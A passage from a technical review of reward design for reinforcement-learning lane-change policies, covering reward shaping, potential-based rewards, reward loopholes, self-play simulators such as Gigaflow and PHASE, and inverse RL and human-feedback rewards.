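The two choices have equal expected reward when the short gap carries a 13 per cent risk of a crash. Below that risk, pulling out has the higher expected reward. Lowering the tolerated risk to 1 in 10,000 would require a crash penalty of about 13,000. The policy faces this choice repeatedly in training, unlike the one in the comparison with a parked car, so this result is a better guide to how the policy will learn to drive.

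### Hints that change the goal

To check for unsafe shaping, the designer determines whether each reward term measures an outcome or favors a particular way of achieving it. Shaping is unsafe in this sense if the extra reward may change which policy is best, whether or not anyone could get hurt. A collision penalty measures an outcome, while a lane-change penalty favors a way of driving and discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

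Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, and thought that two more arguably did. The hints included rewards for passing other vehicles and penalties for leaving the centre of the lane and, in one case, for having the turn signal on. The researchers studied eight of the 13 papers closely, and none of those eight separated the hints from the reward that defined the task or discussed whether the hints could change the best policy.

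The classification involves some judgement. A 2018 reward by Aradi and colleagues encouraged driving in the right-hand lane, as the lane term in highway-env does. Such a term measures obedience to the law where drivers must keep right unless they are passing, as in some American states, but where no such law applies it is only a hint to the agent about how to drive.

Rewarding progress towards a goal can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for moving towards the goal, without penalising it for moving away. It learned to ride in circles near the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. Klassen's lecture slides (2016) reduce the problem to a short row of positions. Each step has a reward of -1, a step forward earns a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal earns 100.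 One step forward and one step back then give a net reward of 1, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal.

The standard remedy is *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising that state is. The extra reward for moving from s to the next state s′ is

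F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In Klassen's example, a step forward then earns a bonus of 3 and a step back loses 3, so going back and forth no longer pays.

The best policy stays the same because almost everything cancels when these extra rewards are added up. For the first two steps of a drive,

F₀ + γF₁ = [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of the state in between cancels out. Over a whole drive, only −Φ(s₀) is left, provided that the potential is zero wherever a drive can end, including after a crash. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so the shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't change how the policies rank.

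Potential-based shaping could stop Huang and colleagues' target-lane term from rewarding hasty lane changes. Suppose the designer uses the term's values on a four-lane road, 1 in the target lane and 0.75 in the lane beside it, as potentials with γ = 0.95. Moving into the target lane earns 0.95 × 1 − 0.75 = 0.2, followed by −0.05 for every step spent there. Staying in the neighbouring lane earns −0.0375 per step. Over an endless drive, both discounted sums come to −0.75. The policy still gets an immediate reward for a promising move, but it gains nothing overall by hurrying. The task reward must then include the benefit of reaching the exit, since the potential no longer supplies one.

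*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves the converse, that apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that for several algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting with better estimates of the Q-values. It can therefore speed up learning, but it cannot correct a reward that undervalues safety, such as one with too small a crash penalty.

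According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robots trained by reinforcement learning relied on hints that are simpler than potential-based rewards but can change the best policy. Writing a good potential also takes some knowledge, because the ideal one is the return that the best policy would obtain from each state, which nobody knows before training.

### Looking for loopholes

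*Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the reward while defeating its purpose. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it blames the learner for correctly optimising a faulty reward, so they speak of learnable loopholes instead. Their check starts with a drive in which a trained policy does something undesirable. The designer calculates the drive's return, changes the drive just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and calculates the return again. If the improved drive scores lower, the reward probably contains a loophole.

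A designer can make the same comparison on an imagined drive before training. Ye and colleagues' 2018 reward doubles the speed reward for a lane change. On an empty road at 60 km/h, the published formula gives 7.5 for ten decisions to stay in lane and 15 for ten lane changes back and forth, so weaving is the better policy. Their trained cars changed lanes only about as often as human drivers, so either the simulation limited how often they could change lanes or the cars did not learn to exploit the reward.

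Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect that designers noticed the obvious ones during training and adjusted the reward to remove them. They report one subtle example, in which a racing car earned more reward for staying near the centre of the track, so it did not take the fastest line through bends.

### The trouble with trial and error

Eight of the ten research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

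Repeatedly changing a reward to suit one algorithm is bad method, even when the final policy drives well. The reward is supposed to define good driving, but these changes mix that definition with workarounds for the algorithm's weaknesses. In the benchmark by Wang, Zhang and Zhao, A2C almost never changed lanes, while PPO did so regularly with the same reward. Someone working only with A2C might have cut the lane-change penalty, and the new reward could have made PPO weave between lanes. Knox and colleagues allow two exceptions. A designer may tune hints kept separate from the main reward, or change the main reward after a drive reveals something new about what people want.

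In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, to write a reward function for a small grid game. The player has to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible, and can eat only when it is not thirsty. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger was enough for the available algorithms to learn the game. Even so, 97 per cent of participants added hints, and 53 per cent submitted a reward function whose best policy failed at the task in at least some grid layouts.

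This usually happened because participants rated how good each situation was without considering how the ratings would add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The order is reasonable, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 per step without risking the walk to the food. Similarly, a driving reward that gives a little for every second of safe following could keep a car behind a truck.

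Booth and colleagues also ranked 5,196 rewards for this game by how well a policy trained on each one performed, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1, so a reward that worked well with one discount factor was little more likely than the rest to work well with the other. Of 22 participants whose choices allowed a comparison, 15 had tried a reward that clearly outperformed their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a lenient test, because a discarded reward had to do better with only one of the three. The game is also far simpler than driving, so the problem could be either milder or worse on the road.

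The remaining warning signs are missing terms, redundant terms and incomplete reporting. A reward does not account for outcomes it does not measure, so the two lane-change rewards from 2026 without a comfort term do not penalize jerk. Redundant terms count the same outcome twice, as when a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both include damage to the car. Only one of the ten papers gave its reward, discount factor, termination rule and time step in full. Such omissions can hide serious faults, since the tolerated crash risk in the four-lane task depended heavily on the discount factor.

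### Rewards written since the audit

The audit's counts come from papers that are now six to nine years old, and no later study seems to have repeated the scoring on newer rewards. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found no validation framework for driving rewards except these manual checks, which they considered hard to apply because driving is too complex to search by hand for every behaviour a reward might accidentally encourage. They recommend automating the search with programs that generate critical traffic situations. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* sorts newer reward terms by purpose and by how often the policy receives them, which is useful to designers but does not test the rewards.

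Individual cases suggest the old faults persist. The four-lane reward in HighJax, published in 2026, fails the ordering check. In a 400-step drive, a car that travels at 30 m/s in the rightmost lane and crashes halfway scores about 99, while one parked in that lane scores 40. Wang, Zhang and Zhao's 2021 reward also fails if the car makes at least eight decisions at 40 km/h before crashing, because it has then earned more than the penalty of 1. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues' reward passes, with −1 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. Three rewards are far too few to estimate how common the fault is today.

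Software can do some of this testing. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the reward as a small state machine, with states such as one in which the safety reward falls and one in which the comfort reward falls. The program UPPAAL then searches the possible behaviour of a simplified vehicle model for violations of the designer's rules. One rule is that the comfort reward must fall when acceleration or turning exceeds 80 per cent of its maximum. Another is that other rewards must not make up for a loss of safety reward, which is close to what the ordering check tests. When a rule is violated, UPPAAL returns an example, so the designer can correct the reward before training. The results are only as reliable as the vehicle model and the rules, and a rule about courteous lane changes would be as hard to write as a reward for them.

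## Self-play: training with copies of the learner as traffic

Rule-based, replayed and learned traffic all depend on a description or recording of how people drive. Self-play appears to need neither, because copies of the policy being trained drive the other cars. Each car passes its own view of the road to the same network, which returns an action for that car alone. Training one network for all the cars saves computing time and memory, according to *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026). A road with fifty cars also yields fifty cars' worth of experience at every time step.

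The traffic also improves as the learner does. At first every car drives badly, but later each has to cope with competent drivers that have their own destinations. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) calls this an automatic curriculum and credits the same principle with breakthroughs in games such as Go and Dota.

Self-play is attractive for lane changes because the car behind is also learning. Unlike a replayed car, it reacts when another car cuts in, and unlike an IDM car, it can speed up to close the gap. Self-play also creates situations that nobody has recorded, whereas behavioural cloning learns from a fixed and narrow set of human demonstrations, as *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes.

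### Why self-play suits chess better than driving

In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. A strategy that does well against the best possible opponent does at least as well against any other, because an opponent can't gain by playing differently. A chess program can therefore practise against itself without knowing how people play.

Drivers mostly share the goal of getting past each other without a crash. They need to agree on who goes first, and more than one agreement works. Suppose the ego vehicle is trying to move into a gap in front of another car, the follower. The table gives invented rewards, with the ego vehicle's first and the follower's second.

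| | Follower makes room | Follower holds its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle pulls in | 1.0, 0.9 | −10, −10 |
| Ego vehicle waits | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.9, 1.0 |

If followers always make room, a car does best to pull in, and if cars always pull in, followers do best to make room. Training can settle on this convention and stay there. It can just as well settle on the opposite one, in which the ego vehicle waits and the follower holds its speed. Copies of the policy avoid crashes under either convention, so testing it among copies can't show which one human drivers follow.

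Suppose training settled on pulling in, and the car then meets human followers who make room with probability q. Pulling in gives an average reward of q − 10(1 − q), and waiting gives 0.8q + 0.9(1 − q), so pulling in is better only if q is above 0.982. In training q was 1, so pulling in gave the higher reward. If one human driver in ten holds their speed, pulling in gives −0.1 on average and waiting gives 0.81. Further self-play wouldn't correct the mistake, because no copy holds its speed.

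Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a policy by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They set up 63 situations in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if both kept their speed. A line on the side road marked where its driver should give way. The policy drove both cars, and there were no collisions, but in 59 per cent of the situations the car on the main road gave way even though it had priority. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome in only one situation. The copies evidently avoided collisions by using some other cue to settle priority, one that a human driver would not know about.

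The reward in that study had no term for giving way, so nothing favoured the human convention. Maps encode some other conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, but not who should make room in a lane change. In *TerraZero*, the policy learned to keep left on maps of places with left-hand traffic, where the map stores each lane's direction and the reward penalises driving the wrong way.

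### Gigaflow's billion kilometres

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, took self-play much further than earlier driving research. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users trying to reach random destinations. One training run covers a trillion steps of 0.3 seconds, or about 9,500 years of driving and 1.6 billion km, and takes under ten days on eight graphics processors. At the team's estimate of less than $5 per million km, the run costs less than $8,000.

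The policy's training included no human driving. It also included little fast driving, since 1.6 billion km in 9,500 years is an average of 19 km/h. Most of the experience was uneventful, so the training program discarded about 80 per cent of it and kept the steps where an action turned out noticeably better or worse than predicted.

Self-play removed the need to write rules for other drivers, but the reward still needed careful design. The reward, which the team calls minimalistic, adds up nine terms, for reaching goals, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, moving forward, reversing, red lights and elapsed time. The lane term has separate parts for heading and centring. The time penalty stops while a car is stationary, so that it does not discourage waiting. Red lights never last longer than ten seconds, because with discounted rewards a long wait could make it worthwhile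 to drive through. The small reward for moving forward helped to prevent gridlock.

The team addresses the problem of conventions by making the copies behave differently from one another. Each car draws its own reward weights at random at the start of a drive. The penalty for a crash is between 0 and 3, plus 0.1 for each m/s of speed, and the reward for reaching a goal is 1. At 10 m/s, the crash penalty therefore ranges from 1 for the most reckless driver to 4 for the most careful. The policy receives the weights of the car it is driving but not those of the others. Some cars drive cautiously, others are likely to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. Up to 5 per cent of cars also sometimes fail to detect other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at arbitrary moments. The team leaves the experience of these impaired cars out of training, so the policy learns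 to cope with such drivers without learning to drive like them.

In the lane-change example, this variety pushes q below 1, and pulling in without checking stops being worthwhile. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they want a driver that doesn't rely on other people's cooperation for safety. But they had to choose which kinds of driver to include and in what proportions, and they did not take those proportions from recordings. Their method therefore still depends on a model of human drivers, though a looser one, in the form of a range of behaviour that hopefully includes how people drive.

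The random weights also determine when cars change lanes. The team drove the same nuPlan scenes with 200 different sets of weights and grouped the resulting paths. A car with a high weight on centring stayed in its lane even where changing lanes would have helped it progress, because crossing the lane marking reduced its reward. Lane changes also depended on the distance at which a goal counted as reached, which varied between 2 and 12 metres in training. When this distance was short, cars changed lanes to get close enough, and when it was long, they could reach the goal from the lane they were in. None of these settings specifies when a lane change would be sensible or polite.

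In one merging test, an obstruction forces several motorway lanes into one. After a billion training steps, the cars avoided collisions, but those further from the open lane did not get through. After ten billion, cars sometimes merged even from the farthest lane. Every car succeeded in all 100 trials only after 100 billion steps, or 90 million km. The same policy drove all the cars, so the test shows that copies can learn to merge with each other.

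### What Gigaflow's results measure

Gigaflow beat earlier programs on all three benchmarks it was tested on. The table compares its scores with the best earlier results that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list. Each score has a maximum of 100, and the team devised its own score for Waymax.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier result | What controls the other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 routes | 93 | 90 | Rules, including lane changes |
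| nuPlan, standard scenes | 93.8 | 92.2 | IDM, along lane centres |
| Waymax | 99.2 | At most 94.3 | IDM, along recorded paths |

The abstract's claim that the policy outperformed earlier ones "amidst human drivers" is misleading, because in nuPlan and Waymax the recordings supply only the map and the starting positions, and IDM then controls the speed of the other cars. The policy was trained without IDM cars, so the results are good evidence that it can handle unfamiliar traffic, but not that human drivers would understand what it does.

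The lead in nuPlan is also small. PDM-Hybrid, a planner built largely on hand-written rules, scored 92.1. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that a planner can do well on these scenes just by following the lane and checking for collisions, so a high score is weak evidence that it can negotiate with other drivers.

In a separate test among copies, the cars drove over 3 million km between incidents. Each world contained 50 cars, all with reward weights set for careful driving, including the highest collision penalty. The team removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement, let each car decide 15 times a second instead of about three, and made every car treat itself as slightly larger than it was. A goal counted as reached from 10 metres away, so a car could often reach it from a neighbouring lane. The cars averaged about 20 km/h.

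Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare their simulated distance between incidents with the average American distance per police-reported crash, which is less than a third as long. Their definition of an incident is stricter, since it includes any contact or departure from the road. But the human figure comes from driving among other people at all speeds and in all weather, while the simulated figure measures how rarely careful copies of one policy hit each other.

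The test also shows that a lenient reward can produce a very safe driver when safety and progress rarely conflict. The penalty for a crash at 10 m/s was 4, equal to the reward for reaching four goals. Even if the goals had been a kilometre apart, the rewards would have offset the penalties at about one crash every 4 km, and the trained policy crashed hundreds of thousands of times less often than that.

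The policy scored 0.62 on the 2023 version of Waymo's realism meta-metric, on which copies of the recorded trajectories score 0.72. It did worst on speed, where it matched the recordings less closely than most learned models in the comparison did.

### Self-play at motorway speed

*Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, published in April 2026, applies self-play to motorways. All but one of its authors work for PlusAI, a company that develops self-driving trucks. Their system, PHASE, trains one policy to drive both cars and articulated trucks at up to 40 m/s. Each vehicle receives a goal position, a target speed and a limit on how hard it may accelerate and brake.

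A program generates synthetic training scenes by searching maps of 22 stretches of American motorway for pairs of start and goal positions. Early in training, 40 per cent of the goals are in a different lane from the start. That share later rises to between 50 and 60 per cent, and most scenes become more crowded. The scene generator therefore largely determines whether a vehicle should change lanes, while the policy learns when to change and which gap to use.

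The reward has eight terms. Where the table gives two weights, the penalty grows as training proceeds.

| Term | Weight | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | +3.3 | Reaching the goal |
| Progress | +0.25, falling to 0 | Getting closer to the goal |
| Lane boundary | +0.005 | Each time step without touching a lane marking |
| Collision | −1.0 to −2.7 | The vehicle at fault |
| Road edge | −0.9 to −2.4 | Hitting the edge of the road |
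| Early termination | −8.3 to −22.3 | Distance to the goal when the drive is cut short |
| Heading | −0.09 | Angle to the lane, increasingly near the goal |
| Speed | −0.07 | Difference from the target speed |

By the end of training, a vehicle that reaches its goal at the wrong speed or at an angle to the lane gets a tenth of the goal reward, and one that does both gets a hundredth.

Three parts of the design deal with how a lane change looks. The heading term discourages late ones. Its size is

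angle to the lane × (1 − time to goal / 5 s)

with the bracket kept between 0 and 1. The time to goal is the remaining distance divided by the present speed. A car travelling at 25 m/s can steer across the lanes without any heading penalty while it is more than 125 metres from its goal. At 62.5 metres the term has half its full weight. A late change also needs a larger angle, because crossing 3.5 metres in two seconds at that speed takes an average of 4 degrees, compared with 1.6 degrees for a five-second change. Both effects make it better to change lanes early. This is a more sensible incentive than Huang and colleagues' constant penalty for being in the wrong lane.

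The simulator ends a drive as soon as the goal lies behind the vehicle. Otherwise, a car still in the next lane as it drew level with its goal could turn sharply and try to reach it sideways. Early in training, this rule also saves the time the policy would spend driving away from its goal.

The penalty for missing the goal seems dangerously large as published. If the distance is in metres, a car that passes its goal one lane (3.5 metres) to the side receives a penalty of 29 at the start of training, while the penalty for causing a collision is 1. The car would therefore score better by forcing its way in and crashing. The low collision rate in PHASE's tests suggests that the program scales distances down before applying the weight, but the paper does not mention any scaling. Readers therefore cannot work out from the published reward how much collision risk a car should accept to avoid missing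 a lane change.

PPO normally includes a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. To encourage gentle control, PHASE replaces this bonus with a penalty, separate from the reward, for departing from a fixed set of probabilities that favours little change in acceleration and little steering. Suppose these probabilities are 60 per cent for holding the present acceleration and 20 per cent each for increasing or reducing it. A policy that always holds it incurs a penalty of ln(1/0.6), or about 0.5, and one that always reduces it incurs ln(1/0.2), or about 1.6. A policy that matches the probabilities exactly incurs no penalty. A policy can still brake hard when the gain in reward outweighs the penalty.

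PHASE's collision rule favours drivers who cut in. It penalises only the vehicle at fault, defined as the one behind, or both vehicles if neither is clearly behind. A driver who cuts in and is hit from the rear therefore receives no collision penalty. In the earlier example, the ego vehicle's −10 disappears, and the follower has to make room. Under traffic law, however, the driver changing lanes should generally give way. The team found the rule important for stable training, which is plausible because it stops the policy from being penalised for crashes it could do little about. A rule that also considered who had just changed lanes might have kept that benefit.

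### How well PHASE does on recorded roads

The main test used 512 ten-second scenes, each with at least one lane change, from exiD, a set of recordings from German motorways. PHASE, which had not been trained on these roads, took over the vehicles at the start of each scene. It reached the goal without causing a collision with another vehicle in 96.3 per cent of cases. The 2025 self-play method of Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, trained on the same synthetic scenes as PHASE, did so in 26.6 per cent. Over five seconds, PHASE's vehicles were on average 2.4 metres from their recorded positions, compared with 6.6 metres for the older method.

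Part of that gap comes from the network, since the older method's success rate rose to 43.7 per cent when the team gave it the same network as PHASE. The older method was also designed for town driving. Tests with parts of PHASE removed are more informative about its design. Success fell to 83.9 per cent without the gradual changes to reward and traffic, and to 87.3 per cent when crowded scenes were allowed to dominate training.

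A vehicle collided with another in 0.7 per cent of cases, or roughly once every 24 minutes of driving. That is acceptable for simulated traffic but far less safe than human driving. The vehicles were again interacting with copies of themselves, so the test shows that they can change lanes around each other on unfamiliar roads from realistic starting positions, but not how a person behind them would respond.

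The second test measured realism. A motion-forecasting network turned each trajectory into a list of numbers, and the team compared the distributions of these numbers for simulated and real traffic. They used the *Fréchet distance*, which compares the averages and spreads of two distributions; smaller values mean a closer match. The distance was 5.52 for PHASE and 6.35 for traffic based on IDM. The 33,398 real trajectories came from PlusAI's private logs, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. The paper also doesn't report the distance between two samples of real traffic, which would show how much of the 5.52 reflects a difference between simulated and real traffic. The 13 per cent improvement over IDM is modest, given that IDM has no rule for steering, and the comparison includes no traffic model trained on recordings.

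### The attempt in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues hope to put a self-play policy on the streets of Tartu. They followed Gigaflow's approach using PufferDrive, an open-source simulator. According to *Pictura* (2026), the released version of PufferDrive lacks several of Gigaflow's features. The Tartu team added its own versions of some of them and trained two kinds of network, a simpler one called Deep Sets and a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models.

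On the CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 routes, the two scored 30 and 29, while Gigaflow scored 93. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one difference.

| | Gigaflow | Tartu study |
|---|---|---|
| Training map | Variants of eight CARLA maps | 436 km of lanes in Tartu |
| Network parameters | 6 million | About 0.6 million |
| Driving experience | 9,500 years | 630 years (Deep Sets), 57 years (transformer) |
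| Longest training drive | 6 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Reward for a waypoint | 1 | 0.25 |
| Crash penalty at 10 m/s | 1 to 4 | 0 to 2 |

Gigaflow had the advantage of training on variants of CARLA's maps. Sisask and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar road shapes explain why their cars sometimes stopped halfway round tight bends. In early experiments, larger networks made little difference, though they would also have needed longer training.

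The transformer scored low mainly because it broke traffic rules and left its route. It had 0.02 collisions with vehicles per kilometre on these routes, fewer than Gigaflow's 0.07, and the two had broadly similar collision rates across all three sets of CARLA routes. It had learned what every copy needs to learn to avoid a crash, but was much weaker on rules that its reward left out or described badly.

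Red lights are the clearest case of a badly described rule. The team reviewed 110 violations by the transformer. In about 84 per cent, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car is not yet fully in the junction, but the training reward did not. The other 16 per cent were reward hacking. The simulator represented a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction and penalised any car that touched it, so the cars learned to go round the end of the line by swinging into the oncoming lane. Gigaflow had very few such violations. Sisask and colleagues believe its lights and penalty worked in much the same way, and they can't explain the difference.

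The 117 stop-sign violations they reviewed have a simpler explanation, which is that the team chose not to penalise cars for driving over the line because the Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common there. In 62 per cent of the violations, the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24 per cent, it gave way but stopped before or beyond the line. The remaining 14 per cent were dangerous, because the car failed to stop when it should have.

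In some failures, the policy relied on cooperation that other cars didn't provide. When it pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming CARLA car, both braked, and then neither did anything to clear the road. Copies of the policy could have learned together how to resolve this, but a rule-based driver wouldn't have learned the same behavior.

Lane changes went better. The car started in the wrong lane for its next turn in 128 situations and turned from the wrong lane in only one of them. It usually moved over early and gradually before right turns, but it changed lanes only one to three seconds before left turns. In heavy traffic, a lane change that late would often depend on another driver making room. The reward had no term that encouraged the policy to prepare earlier.

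The study also found that random reward weights produce different kinds of driver. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1 made up a tenth of the traffic, so about 19 per cent of random pairs would include one, but these cars were involved in 49 per cent of collisions. The other driver's level of caution made little difference, which suggests that a cautious policy offers only limited protection against a reckless driver nearby.

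### More practice or more varied traffic

Simulator speed is one reason to hope that more training will remove such faults. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues measured PufferDrive at 745,000 steps per second on one server-grade graphics processor, counting each car's step separately. At that speed, 100 billion steps take about a day and a half. Their own simulator, TerraZero, reached 1.3 million steps per second on the same hardware and 2.8 million on eight processors. They list Gigaflow at 530,000 on eight, but that was before it began discarding uninformative experience, which raised its speed to 1.2 million.

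Distelzweig and colleagues trained policies in PufferDrive for that many steps and tested them at intervals on 1,000 difficult scenes. A policy with a simple reward for reaching the goal and avoiding crashes caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself. It caused about ten times as many among IDM cars, and the rate did not fall steadily with more training. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, made the gap larger. IDM cars yield readily and should be easy to drive among, so the result suggests that the policy had come to depend on behavior that only its copies shared. It caused the most collisions among replayed human drivers, though some of those may have happened because the replayed cars could not react.

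These policies had fixed rewards. Distelzweig and colleagues regard Gigaflow's random reward weights as an effective remedy, but note that Gigaflow needed 1.6 billion km of driving and that the designer must choose a range for every weight instead of a value. Their simple self-play policy scored 67 on nuPlan's standard scenes, while Gigaflow scored 93.8. Gigaflow trained for ten times as many steps, so variety among the drivers may explain only part of the difference.

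*TerraZero*, written mainly by employees of the self-driving company Applied Intuition, uses more varied traffic. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues warn that a policy playing only against itself can settle into "degenerate, perfectly symmetric equilibria". They therefore randomise the reward weights, as Gigaflow does, and add drivers that the policy does not control. Some follow IDM in a normal, assertive or cautious style and may switch styles during a drive. Others use a rule-based planner similar to PDM-Closed. The simulation also includes parked cars, crashed vehicles, roadworks and pedestrians who step into the road.

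The resulting policy scored 94.2 on nuPlan's standard scenes, slightly above Gigaflow and two points above PDM-Closed. But IDM controls the other cars in that benchmark, and TerraZero, unlike Gigaflow, had trained with IDM cars. Its score is therefore weaker evidence than Gigaflow's that a policy can handle drivers it hasn't trained with. Training with IDM cars also brings back the hand-written drivers that self-play was supposed to make unnecessary. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues instead add 30 minutes of recorded human driving to pull self-play towards human driving conventions.

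## Using human driving data in place of hand-written reward terms

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues use a self-play reward that covers only reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. They rely on half an hour of recorded human driving for what designers usually write into a reward by hand, such as sensible speeds and gaps, and giving way. Other researchers use human data to obtain the reward itself, either by inferring it from recorded lane changes or by fitting it to people's judgements of simulated ones.

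### Inferring a reward from recorded lane changes

*Inverse reinforcement learning* takes recorded driving and searches for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward and searches for driving that scores well. *Human-like decision making for autonomous lane change driving* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the inverse method to lane changes from the NGSIM recordings.

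The designer first chooses a set of features, which are numbers that describe a trajectory, such as its average speed. The reward of a trajectory τ is a weighted sum of its features f, and the program has to find the weights λ:

R(τ) = λ₁f₁(τ) + λ₂f₂(τ) + …

Drivers are not perfectly consistent, so the *maximum-entropy* version of the method assumes that they choose better trajectories more often, but not always:

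P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Σ exp(R(τᵢ))

The sum runs over the trajectories the driver could have taken from the same starting point. Many probability distributions match the average features of the recorded driving. This one adds the fewest further assumptions, which is what "maximum entropy" means.

Suppose a driver is stuck behind a truck and a faster car is approaching in the next lane. The program currently adds 0.5 to the reward for each m/s of speed gained and subtracts 1 for each m/s² of braking forced on the driver behind.

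| Option | Speed gained | Braking forced | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the truck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23% |
| Let the other car pass, then change lanes | 2 m/s | 0 | 1.0 | 63% |
| Change lanes at once | 3 m/s | 2 m/s² | −0.5 | 14% |

If the recorded driver let the other car pass, she gained 2 m/s and forced no braking. The averages under the program's probabilities are 1.68 m/s and 0.28 m/s². She gained more speed and forced less braking than predicted, so the program raises the weight on speed and makes the weight on braking more negative. It repeats this over all recordings until the predicted averages match the recorded ones. Jiang and colleagues also penalize large weights to keep the program from fitting chance patterns in the data, which makes the match only approximate.

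The driving data determine the weights, but the designer still chooses the features. If no feature measures the distance to the exit, a driver who stays behind a truck because her exit is near will appear to care little about speed. Jiang and colleagues also add their own safety and comfort costs to the inferred cost, then model the lane change as a game in which the ego vehicle moves first and the other driver responds. In their example, the ego vehicle's cost of changing lanes is 3.2 if the other driver yields and 5.1 if the other driver accelerates, while its cost of staying is 4.3 and 6.2, respectively. Changing lanes has the lower cost by 1.1 in both cases, so the example does not show what the ego vehicle gains by predicting the response.

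A simpler method is to measure what drivers do and reward the policy for doing the same. Li and Liu (2021), in *Personalized Lane Change Decision Algorithm Using Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach*, put ten drivers aged 20 to 26 in a moving simulator. Each made 50 lane changes on roads with speed limits from 60 to 90 km/h, and pressed a button on the steering wheel when starting one. Li and Liu then picked three drivers with clearly different styles and fitted straight lines showing how their margins grew with speed. Taking the speeds to be in m/s, the lines give these times to collision at 20 m/s (72 km/h):

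| Driver | To the car ahead | To the car ahead in the target lane |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 5.7 s | 5.2 s |
| Normal | 3.9 s | 4.3 s |
| Aggressive | 2.6 s | 3.3 s |

The defensive driver began changing lanes with more than twice as much time to spare behind the car ahead as the aggressive driver. An average of their margins would suit neither driver, which is a good reason to fit a reward to one person at a time. However, the simulated cars drove at constant speeds and did not react to anyone, so the drivers had no chance to show which gaps they would take when the car behind might slow down to let them in.

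### Many rewards fit the same driving

Recordings never determine a reward completely. In the truck example, adding 10 to the reward of all three options leaves the probabilities unchanged, because every exponential grows by the same factor. If each trajectory lasts five seconds, a reward that includes a bonus of two points per second for being on the road therefore fits the recordings exactly as well as the same reward without the bonus. The two rewards can still lead to different policies, because a car that crashes and ends the drive early loses the rest of the bonus.

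The penalty for a crash is especially hard to infer because the recordings contain hardly any crashes. Every recorded driver who avoids a crash pushes the fitted crash penalty up, and only the separate penalty on large weights limits it. Suppose the penalty on large weights is k times the square of each weight, the truck example has a fourth option that ends in a crash, and 1,000 recorded drivers all avoid it. With the other weights held fixed, the fitted crash penalty is 3.5 for k = 1 and 7.4 for k = 0.01. The first value implies that drivers in this situation crash 0.7 per cent of the time, and the second implies 0.015 per cent, a difference due entirely to the choice of k because the recordings are the same.

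Different motives can also produce the same trajectory. The driver who let the faster car pass may have been courteous, or she may have been afraid of being hit. A policy that learns only to avoid being hit will pull out in front of any car it predicts will brake.

### Asking people which lane change they prefer

A designer who cannot write down what makes a lane change natural can show people two examples and ask which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is widely used to develop language models, fits a reward to these answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues tried it in the SUMO traffic simulator in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Lane Changing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

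The researchers first trained a policy with PPO and an ordinary reward, which gave −10 for a collision, −1 for a lane change and up to 1 per step for speed. They used this policy to produce 6,000 sets of five- or eight-second clips. People with either a conservative or an aggressive driving style compared clips in pairs and could skip a pair if they had no preference. The study does not report how many people took part or how much driving experience they had.

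A small network then learned to predict from the recorded states whether a rater would prefer a clip. It used the same −log p loss as SMART, where p is the probability the network gave to the rater's actual answer. The network's output replaced the original reward, and PPO trained the policy further. PPO updated only the last two layers of the policy network, which protected its basic driving skills.

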